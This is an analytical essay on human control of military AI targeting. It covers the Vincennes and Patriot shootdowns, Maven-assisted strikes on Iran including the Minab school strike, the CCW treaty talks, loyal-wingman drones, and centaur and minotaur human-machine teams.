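On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry supports a weaker claim. Aegis recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew had to interpret the data themselves, and crew members told the captain that the plane was descending toward the ship and had sent a military code.

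The machine's sensors worked. Later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The display made these errors easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from smaller consoles and call it out during a gun battle. The captain had full power to hold fire and was clearly answerable, but he was mistaken about the aircraft and had only a few minutes to correct the mistake.

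In the Patriot cases of 2003, the machine failed first. During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile.

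Horowitz and Kahn trace both accidents to faults in the Patriot's automatic tracking and friend-or-foe identification equipment, human errors, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The display gave the crews a confident but wrong classification and few ways to check it. The crews were at fault for accepting it, but the army had taught them to, and ignoring a real missile would have put their own battery at risk.

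The crew of the *Vincennes* should have relied more on the machine's data, and the Patriot crews less. A general instruction to trust machines, or to distrust them, would have helped in one case and hurt in the other. In all three shootdowns, the operators needed a quick way to check their beliefs against an independent source, such as an answered radio call or a second radar.

### A thousand targets in a day

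Since then, the volume of attacks has grown enormously. O'Connor reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the American software company Palantir. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Commanders could then choose a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on a screen.

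Maven is not an autonomous weapon, since people approve the strikes. But approving a strike does not necessarily mean controlling it, especially under time pressure. A single team reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours, one after another, would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per target, but keeping ten teams at work around the clock would take about thirty teams on eight-hour shifts.

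The number of people who reviewed targets in Iran does not appear to be public. The nearest figure comes from Kahn and colleagues, who write that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. If twenty people working in three shifts handled a thousand targets in a day, each target would get just under ten minutes of one person's time. With two thousand people, each target could get sixteen hours. The twenty may have been just as accurate, but at that pace they would have had to leave nearly all of the checking to the software.

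This calculation assumes that review happens on the day of the strike, but it often starts earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets in Iran, built up over decades. Military lawyers check the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If ten teams spread these reviews over 48 hours, they would have about 29 minutes per target, on top of any checks analysts had made over the years. The strikes on the first day of the war may therefore have been the best prepared.

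The average pace then slowed. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, ten teams would have about 42 minutes for each target. But preparation time probably also shrank, since Maven could read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' windows for review were "exceedingly small".

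How much time is enough depends on the target. Fourteen minutes is plenty for a radar that was transmitting this morning. If the target is a building that may have changed hands, fourteen minutes is long enough for an internet search but may be too short to obtain a new satellite image.

It also depends on how often the software is wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they cover only the recognition of objects in images, which is one part of identifying a target. Evidence from actual strikes is scarcer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence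 that it had reduced harm to civilians.

Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked. He thinks the greatest risk is that armed forces do not check the results of their strikes, whoever made the decisions, and so never learn whether their tools help.

### The Minab school strike

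On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170 dead. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays officials' account to CNN that the compound had entered the target database well over ten years before the strike. Satellite images taken three years after that entry showed a fence between the school and the compound and a separate entrance for the school, but the record was not updated.

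The information was available elsewhere. The school had run a public website for years, according to a Reuters investigation that The Business Standard republished as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The New Arab reports that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

Nearly all accounts describe the target record as out of date, but they differ on whether AI helped turn it into a strike. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said the armed forces mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound would have been on a list that people compiled in advance. They thought AI might even have prevented the strike by comparing old images with new ones. Klare notes that officials also told the *New York Times*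 in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But Klare also describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

The case against the software grew stronger in September. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

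These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Analysts may have left a false entry in the database, and reviewers may then have accepted it because they had come to trust the system. In that case, the software could have worked as intended, as Palantir says, while people relied on it too much, as the investigators say. Bloomberg's sources seem to have been closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's, but all were anonymous. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to publish what the reviewers saw, how long they had, and whether anyone asked for a fresh image.

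On present evidence, lack of knowledge explains the strike better than lack of time. If reviewers had a day or two, as Albergotti's account implies, they had time to find the school's website. More teams reading the same old record would probably have approved the strike too. A better safeguard would be to require a recent image or another independent source before anyone could approve a target that had been on the list for years.

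The people who chose the target relied on a false description of the school as a military compound, so they probably did not intend to attack a school. Unless someone knowingly accepted the risk of hitting civilians, the attack is unlikely to be a war crime. It may still have breached the duty to verify targets, since an internet search was surely feasible.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when automated systems fail, human operators can shield the systems' designers and owners from blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest to the accident takes most of the blame despite having had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the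 speed sensors, leaving startled pilots to fly a plane whose behavior they did not understand. Much of the later criticism focused on the pilots' mistakes.

Van Diggelen and colleagues apply the idea to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control back to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver is legally responsible and can steer, but has no time to understand the situation. They conclude that designers must never give a person a moral decision without the time and information to make it.

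In terms of the four parts of human control, a moral crumple zone arises when people are answerable for an attack but lacked the knowledge, time or power to control it. It differs from a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed, because someone is unfairly blamed. The operator who approves forty strikes an hour is an obvious candidate. If the thirty-first target turns out to be a clinic, the log will contain that operator's name and the time of the click, but it may contain nothing about the official who set the pace.

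The Patriot crews fit this description fairly well, since they had a minute to act on a wrong classification and their training favored accepting it. The captain of the *Vincennes* fits it less well, because his crew misreported data that the ship's system had recorded correctly. Minab is harder to judge. Albergotti's sources blame analysts who missed changes in satellite images, but The New Arab reports that analysts had been unable to update all the records before the war began. If the analysts had asked for more staff and their superiors had refused, it would be unfair to put most of the blame on the analysts.

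Blaming the software can protect people too. Talk of overreliance on AI can make a commander's decision sound like a technical fault, even when the commander chose to strike a thousand targets in a day knowing how many reviewers were available. The idea of a moral crumple zone also does not excuse every operator. Soldiers have always acted in a hurry and on poor information, and the law has judged them by what they could reasonably have known. An operator who could have rejected a doubtful target but did not bother to look shares the blame, however badly the system was designed.

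### What states have agreed

States have accepted parts of this analysis, mostly in non-binding documents. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Kahn and colleagues quote its request that states train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". They also quote the May 2025 draft of the UN experts' text on autonomous weapons, under which states would take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible" the same bias.

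Drafts of the UN text also refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Most governments can accept this phrase because each can decide for itself what is enough, as with the word "appropriate" in the American directive. A state could argue that 86 seconds is enough in a fast air campaign. Minimum requirements would be easier to enforce. They might include an independent source for each target, an hourly limit on approvals, or an expiry time for unused target records.

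The next step was a decision on whether to turn the draft into a treaty. The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Support for international rules beforehand was broad, and Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, treats the 163 countries' votes for a UN resolution on 29 October as evidence of it. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. A protocol would be a treaty attached to the convention, binding on the states that joined it. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

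The conference ran overnight into Saturday and settled for less. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that 128 states took part. Under their mandate, experts must "elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, which could be a binding protocol or a political declaration like the one from 2023. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

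Russia has long maintained that the existing law of war is sufficient without new binding rules. The United States has generally preferred to rely on existing law and national policy. But nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on a legally binding ban. Many of them favor a two-part treaty that would prohibit weapons people cannot adequately control and would regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing".

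Because the text must be adopted by consensus, the United States and Russia can each effectively veto it, as can every other participant. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned antipersonnel mines in 1997. That text would be stronger, but the countries that make many of the weapons would probably not join. If the states stay in Geneva, they keep those countries in the negotiations but risk ending up in 2028 with a document that requires human control without specifying how much a person must know, or how much time they must have, before approving an attack.

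## When a machine counts as a team member

The crews who fired the Patriots and the officers who approved Maven's targets judged results that a machine had already produced. Many armed forces want people and machines to work more closely, acting at the same time and responding to one another. A human-machine team consists of people and machines that work towards one goal and adjust to each other's actions.

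A soldier who sweeps the side of a road for mines with a metal detector is using a tool. An officer who watches a robot do the sweeping, ready to stop it, is supervising a machine. Suppose instead that the robot marks a suspicious spot, waits while the soldier digs there, and then reports a second signal half a meter away. The soldier backs off and sends the robot around to the other side for a better reading. Engineers would call this teamwork because the soldier and the robot each changed what they were doing in response to the other.

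### Four conditions

Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey written partly at the US Army Research Laboratory, distinguishes interaction, collaboration, teaming and "human-autonomy teaming", in which people and autonomous machines have distinct roles and depend on each other. The terms differ only slightly. For example, the survey's definition of teaming adds little to its definition of collaboration beyond the words "partnership" and "communication". Four conditions cover most of what such definitions require: a shared goal, tasks that depend on each other, mutual prediction and adjustment, and communication in both directions.

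A machine can share a goal with people only in a limited sense. A thermostat keeps a house at the temperature its owner wants, but it doesn't care whether the house is cold. For teamwork, it may be enough that the machine's behavior tends toward the result people want. But designers have to turn that result into something the software can measure, and the measure may not match what people want. For example, a scouting drone built to find as many vehicles as possible would keep reporting trucks to a commander who only wanted to know whether the bridge was clear.

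Interdependence is easier to arrange, since it comes from how people divide the work. It requires each side to depend on the other, as when a pilot needs a drone's sensors and the drone needs the pilot's permission to fire. Infantry may rely on a minefield to protect their flank, but they are not interdependent because the mines don't need the infantry for anything.

Prediction does not require understanding either. A chess program can predict its opponent's replies without knowing what it is like to lose, and a drone can estimate where a fighter will be in five seconds from its speed and bank angle. Behavior that depends on reasons is harder to predict. If the fighter's pilot turns away from a target because an airliner has appeared, software that tracks only the fighter's movements may classify the turn as a retreat. People must also be able to predict the machine. Chen and colleagues describe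 a "shared mental model" with two parts, one for the task and one for each member's role and what to expect of it. A pilot who knows the mission but not what the drone does when it runs low on fuel has only the first part.

The fourth condition is communication. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) adopts an earlier framework in which communication is one of three principles, along with transparency and the operator's authority to direct the machine. Sending messages is simple, but choosing the ones a partner needs is much harder. A human wingman might mention smoke over a village even if nobody had listed smoke as something to report. Recent AI models can also describe things their designers never listed, which narrows the gap between machine and human, but somebody still has to tell them what matters on a given day.

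So a machine can meet all four conditions without understanding anything, provided that they describe behavior. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set a stricter condition in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*. They wrote that joint work also rests on a kind of agreement, often unspoken, to keep working together and to warn the others before dropping out. Engineers can build a machine that gives the warning, but that doesn't settle whether a machine can agree to anything.

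"Team member" therefore describes an arrangement rather than a type of machine, and the same road-clearing robot could be a tool one day and a team member the next. The four conditions also don't determine whether a person directs the team (a "centaur" team) or a machine does (a "minotaur" team).

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

A *loyal wingman* is an uncrewed jet that accompanies a crewed fighter and takes orders from its pilot. The US Air Force calls its program to build them Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. In June 2026 it ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. The initial order is for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and the eventual fleet would be about 1,000 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). The interim goal is at least 500 by 2032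 (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The price is classified, but an official told reporters that it meets the target of a third of an F-35's cost, or less than about $30 million each (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*).

The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that will fly their missions. It has ordered the aircraft before choosing the software, which will largely determine how well the aircraft work with a pilot. Six companies are eligible to sell it software, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, won the first round of paid competition. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full license fee only if the software meets its users' needs, judged partly from their feedback.

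Tests have moved quickly. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone, over a Nevada range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In July 2026 a prototype of the Fury fired its first missile, which was inert, at a simulated target, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). That October an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight for the first time, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. A Vengeance prototype then launched a missile from its internal weapons bay, which Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, describes as a first for this kind of drone. None of these tests appears to have combined an order from a fighter's cockpit with a real missile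 launch.

The one serious setback came in April 2026, when a Vengeance prototype crashed in California shortly after takeoff. Vengeance test flights stopped for roughly six weeks until engineers had a software fix. The first operational aircraft should arrive around the end of the decade, and F-22 pilots should be the first to control them from the air.

### One patrol, step by step

Suppose an F-22 pilot goes on patrol with two Fury drones a few years from now. Before takeoff, planners load the patrol area, the places to avoid and the action each drone should take if it loses contact. These settings determine much of what the drones will do, and the pilot may not have chosen any of them.

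Once airborne, the pilot orders the drones to hold a line forty kilometers ahead. An F-22 pilot gave similar orders in a February 2026 test, telling an MQ-20 drone to perform tactical maneuvers, change its waypoints, fly patrol patterns and carry out simulated engagements, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). The software has to turn each order into headings, speeds and turns because the pilot is already flying one aircraft, reading its sensors, assessing threats and making weapons decisions. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* describes flying a second aircraft by hand at the same time as nearly impossible.

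Forty minutes later, one drone detects an unknown aircraft. Its software now has to determine how much of its recorded data to send to the cockpit. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned a conference on 1 December 2026 that the service could be "drowning people in the data" once it connects everything. Trevithick reports that Cropsey wants the system to combine the data into a choice that feels largely intuitive, like using a phone.

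That would help a busy pilot, but simplifying the display leaves things out. If the screen shows a red triangle, the pilot learns the software's conclusion but may not learn that one of three sensors gave a conflicting reading. The pilot would still have the power to refuse, and perhaps enough time, but would know only what the software showed about the target. An intuitive display therefore also needs a quick way to see the evidence behind the software's conclusion.

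In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator will decide whether to release a weapon. In the same statement, General Dale White says the tests show that the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses one aircraft as the target and the drone does the rest, such as moving into range, preparing the missile and launching it. In that case the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon.

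However, "parameters" could cover a wider permission. The pilot might authorize the drone to fire on any hostile aircraft that crosses a set line in the next ten minutes. A human would still have made a decision about releasing weapons, but the software would select the target, and the drone would be an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. The Air Force's promise seems to exclude this, but it would be clearer if it said that the operator must select each target.

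Now suppose that the enemy jams the link. The consequences depend on when it happens:

- If the pilot has not yet chosen a target, the promise means that the drone must not fire. It can still fly, and drones commonly have a preset response to a lost link, such as circling or heading home.
- If the pilot has authorized a shot and the link fails before the missile leaves, the case is less clear. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not to engage targets after losing contact unless an authorized operator had already selected them. On that rule the drone could still shoot. But it could not learn that the pilot had changed their mind.
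- If the missile is already in flight, the situation resembles any other long-range shot. The AIM-120 used in the tests carries its own radar for the last part of its flight.

The second case casts doubt on the Air Force's further claim that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", because no designer can guarantee that command when an enemy may jam the link. A designer can make the drone abandon an unfinished attack when it loses contact, though it will then miss some chances to strike.

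Teamwork can continue after the link is lost. Human pilots lose radio contact too, so they agree beforehand what each will do if that happens. If the F-22 pilot knows that a Fury without a link always turns south and climbs, the pilot can plan around it. Prediction can then partly replace communication, as long as nothing happens that the plan didn't cover.

The Fury counts as a team member under the four conditions. The pilot and the drone depend on and communicate with each other, but the drone does most of the adjusting. It follows the pilot's orders, while the pilot mainly has to learn how it behaves.

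### Why armed forces want machine partners

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programs, told reporters drones paired with crewed fighters extend reach, increase survivability and provide "mass", meaning enough aircraft to absorb losses. A drone can fly ahead into the most dangerous airspace, and if the enemy shoots it down, no American dies. It can also carry extra missiles for a fighter that has run out.

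A more general argument is that people and machines are good at different things. Hagos and colleagues credit people with adaptability, intuition and creativity, and machines with computing power and precision. In the patrol, the software would keep two aircraft in position for hours without fatigue, and the pilot might realize that an unknown aircraft flying straight and level with a dead radio was probably an airliner in trouble. Such lists need regular revision because machines keep gaining abilities. They also describe what each partner can do alone, and a team may fail to combine these strengths.

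The other attraction is that one person might direct many machines. In Ukraine, by contrast, one small attack drone can occupy several people. For CCA, Trevithick cites past proposals for three to eight drones per crewed fighter, but says the Air Force's current expectation is unclear. To operate all 1,000 aircraft at once, the service would need about 333 pilots if each controlled three drones, or 125 if each controlled eight.

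A pilot's attention limits how many drones the pilot can direct. If each drone needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes ten seconds, three drones take up a quarter of the pilot's time and eight take up two-thirds. The pilot also has to fly a fighter, possibly under fire. Designers can reduce the number of decisions by giving the drones broader orders, but each decision then covers more situations that the pilot has not seen. Using fewer people therefore conflicts with keeping good human control, and better screens will not fully resolve that conflict.

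### How mixed teams perform

The broadest evidence comes from outside the armed forces. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a small but statistically significant loss. It did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large gain.

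These findings are compatible. If a person identifies 70 percent of aircraft correctly, the software 90 percent and the pair 85 percent, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the software alone. The review also found that combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the software has made a mistake.

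Combinations of people and AI did worst on tasks that required a decision, as approving a target does, and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have improved enormously since then, so there are probably more tasks now on which adding a person would reduce accuracy. These results undermine the assumption that a human check always improves accuracy, but they don't settle whether a person should approve attacks, because armed forces also want someone to be answerable for them.

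Many of the experiments in the review gave people a single piece of advice and recorded what they did with it, which is closer to consulting an adviser than to flying with a wingman. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) is a better example of teamwork. In each team, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer flew a simulated reconnaissance drone to photograph targets, communicating by typed messages. The pilot was a computer program in ten teams, another inexperienced volunteer in ten, and an experimenter trained to coordinate well in ten.

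The teams with the expert pilot did best. The teams with the program matched the all-human novice teams in overall mission performance but dealt with individual targets less efficiently. The program could fly, but it was weak at coordination, especially at giving teammates information before they asked for it. Related analyses found that its human teammates also volunteered less information, apparently because the program communicated poorly.

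The program was older software that struggled with ordinary typed language, which current models handle easily. The comparison with the expert is probably the more lasting result, because it shows how much a team gains when one member anticipates what the others need. Modern software might well supply that skill, but someone has to test it under realistic conditions. Volunteers in a simulator work in a quiet room without fear of dying. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, by O'Neill and colleagues, found that most were confined to laboratories.

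### Trust, before and after an error

A machine gains trust most reliably by performing well. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined 69 correlations and 47 experimental effects. The robot's own qualities, above all its performance, had the strongest association with trust. The surroundings had a moderate association, and the person's characteristics had little.

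But a pilot should trust the drone only about as much as it deserves, which is hard after seeing it make errors. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked volunteers to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated detector. The volunteers trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was more reliable than they were. Explaining why the detector might err restored their trust, even when the detector did not deserve it.

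People behaved differently in an apparent emergency. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided 26 volunteers to a meeting room, performing badly on the way for half of them. Then the building filled with artificial smoke, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed toward an unfamiliar exit. All 26 followed it, although they could have left by the door they had come in through.

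The volunteers looking for soldiers had time to compare the detector's answers with the photographs, and their mistakes had minor consequences. The volunteers in the smoke had to act at once, and the robot looked as if somebody had put it there for such emergencies. Combat is more like the second situation. A pilot who says in a debriefing that they no longer trust a drone may still accept its red triangle when a missile is coming.

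Training may have helped the West Point cadets resist wrong AI advice, but they were judging pictures at a desk. For CCA, practice with the real aircraft may be the best way to learn how much to trust it. In an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, ordinary airmen rather than engineers or test pilots prepared and controlled the Fury prototypes on every sortie, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. This lets future users see the aircraft's mistakes before anyone's life depends on the aircraft. Helfrich defended the early start by saying that an 85 percent solution now is far better than a perfect one that never comes. He may be right, but then the most useful thing for a pilot to learn is what the aircraft still can't do well. The Air Force also wants software it can replace quickly, so a pilot's experience with one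 version may be a poor guide to the next.

### Attachment to robots

Some soldiers become fond of their machines. The best-known story comes from Joel Garreau's *Bots on the Ground* (*Washington Post*, 2007). During a test, a robot built to clear mines by stepping on them lost one leg after another, as intended, and kept dragging itself forward. The colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane.

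Stories like this do not show how common the feeling is. Julie Carpenter gathered better evidence by interviewing 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists for *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces* (2016). Some had named their robots, and some described anger or sadness when an explosion destroyed one. They said these feelings did not affect their decisions about when to send a robot into danger.

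The interviews are reasonably good evidence that soldiers become attached to robots, but weak evidence that this does no harm. People in a demanding profession are unlikely to report that sentiment interfered with their work, and may not notice if it did. A stronger study would compare how long soldiers hesitate before risking a familiar robot and an identical new one. If they hesitated longer over the familiar one, the robot would be failing at its main purpose, which is to take risks in place of a person.

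Bomb-disposal robots of that period had almost no autonomy. A specialist steered them by remote control, so by the four conditions they were tools. Soldiers have also named tanks and bombers. Attachment therefore seems to come from shared danger and long use, and reveals more about the person than about the machine. Fighter pilots may feel less attached to a drone they know mostly as a symbol on a tablet.

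### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Critics object that machines lack qualities a teammate needs. In *Can robots be teammates?*, Groom and Nass (2007) argued that robots have neither humanlike mental models nor a sense of self, and that human teams might therefore distrust and reject them. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) object on moral grounds in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They hold that collaborators have a roughly similar status as agents who can intend things and answer for them, whereas an AI "co-worker" lacks that status and usually belongs to the employer.

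These differences are larger in war than in an office. A human wingman can die on a mission or face trial for what happens during it. When a Fury is shot down, the Air Force loses up to about $30 million. "Loyal" is also an odd word for a drone, because loyalty means staying when one could leave. A drone that stays with a fighter under fire is following its program, and if it turned away, engineers would look for a fault.

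Calling a drone a teammate could also do practical harm. A pilot who thinks of it as a comrade may check its reports less carefully, as people tend to do with colleagues they like. After a wrongful strike, saying "the team made a mistake" can spread the blame to machines, which cannot bear any. If a human wingman misidentifies an airliner, investigators can ask what the wingman saw and whether the error was reasonable. If a drone does so, they can examine its records, but they must ask whether the pilot who relied on it, the officers who approved it and the company that wrote the software acted reasonably.

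Those who defend calling a machine a team member reply that the term describes a pattern of work and confers no moral status. Klein, Woods and colleagues used "team player" as a standard for designers, who must check that the machine works, as they would with any tool, and also ask whether people can predict it, redirect it and find out what it is about to do. Crews would have been safer if the designers of the Patriot's display had asked those questions. The defenders can add that people already use "team" loosely, as when they call a police dog and its handler a team without thinking that the dog shares legal responsibility.

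This reply is convincing about what researchers mean, but pilots and the public may understand the word differently. An air force that names its drones Fury and Vengeance is not relying on the technical sense alone. Experiments are needed to test whether the word changes behavior. The West Point study cannot show this because it called every adviser, human or AI, a "team member".

In an experiment reported in *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human–Machine Teaming With Autonomous Agents* (2019), Walliser, de Visser and colleagues led participants to regard a software partner as a teammate rather than a tool. The participants felt and behaved more like members of a team, but they performed no better. In a second experiment, participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner before starting, which improved performance.

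The result partly supports each side. The label alone changed people's attitudes but did not make them more effective, which is roughly what the critics fear. The improvement came from the working arrangements that the defenders say they have in mind, and an air force could adopt those regardless of what it called the drone. Before a patrol, clarifying roles would mean telling the pilot which judgments the software will make, which it will leave to the pilot, and what it will do if it cannot reach anyone.

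## Who directs a human-machine team

On patrol, the F-22 pilot gives the orders and the drones carry them out. The software could also direct the humans, telling soldiers where to go and what to shoot, if it monitors more of the battlefield than any officer can. Writers on the subject have called the possible arrangements centaurs and minotaurs, and have also compared the machine to a trained animal, either a dog with its handler or a war elephant with its driver.

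### The centaur

In a centaur team, named after the creature of Greek myth with a man's head and torso on a horse's body, human judgment directs the speed and precision of machines. The Pentagon took the image from chess. In 1998 the champion Garry Kasparov introduced games in which players consulted a chess program but chose the moves themselves, and two amateurs with three ordinary computers later beat a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, drew on such games in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015). He expected mixed teams to win battles as they had won tournaments, with machines combining data and reacting quickly while people handled surprises and moral dilemmas.

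In *AI*, a US Army War College podcast, Scharre and Sparrow (2023) debated who would be in charge, and Scharre conceded that chess programs are now so good that the human "just gets in the way". Kasparov now compares the person to a shepherd, who picks the right program for a task and lets it work. Scharre still wanted people to direct military teams, arguing that a real enemy can do far more than a chess opponent and that some decisions about force may belong to soldiers even if a machine would make them better. The centaur, originally a prediction about which teams would win, is thus now largely a recommendation about which decisions people should keep. Scharre has also grown more worried about speed. In CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), an interview notice from his think tank, he warns of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which war becomes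 too fast and complex for people to follow.

The person in a centaur team needs time to think. Three US Army War College teachers write in the Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* that people add nothing in centaur chess when they have only thirty to sixty seconds per move. They expect machines to increasingly direct fighting units, accept that this may be appropriate, and want to preserve human judgment among the leaders who plan wars. But one of their examples suggests that machine direction is dangerous in fighting units too. By their account, an Israeli system called Lavender flagged people in Gaza as probable militants, and an analyst spent an average of twenty seconds on each, often checking only that the target was a man. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify militants. If the account is right, the software in effect chose the targets, even though a person approved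 each one.

### The minotaur

Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that most future teams will be better described as minotaurs than as centaurs. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, and in these teams the machine will do the thinking while people do the physical work.

One argument about who directs a human-machine team starts from the observation that software does well at tasks people consider intellectual, such as calculating, planning and setting priorities, but robots do badly at things a child does without thinking, such as walking over rubble or picking up an unfamiliar object. The success of military drones has hidden this difference, because the sky has few obstacles and a drone has nothing to pick up.

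Sparrow and Henschke argue that in war, software can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, rank targets, plot a ship's route and run its air defenses. People are still needed to cross mud and snow, haul and load shells, build fortifications, clear a building and service a ship's engines. Critics say machines lack the judgment to choose targets, but Sparrow and Henschke reply that in some engagements every tank or submarine in the area is a lawful target.

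An army can therefore replace the officer who directs the work sooner than the soldier who does it. Sparrow and Henschke find the same pattern in Amazon's warehouses. Software there assigns goods to the most efficient locations, so workers could not find anything without its instructions.

The fourth step explains how a machine could take command without anyone appointing it. Suppose soldiers wear headsets that mark threats and suggest moves. If the suggestions are usually good, soldiers stop going against them, and anyone who still does may endanger the others. In time, the advice acquires "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

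Finally, machine direction is hard for an army to refuse. An army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Commanders also have a duty to avoid friendly fire and needless losses, so if machine direction saves soldiers' lives, they need a justification for refusing it.

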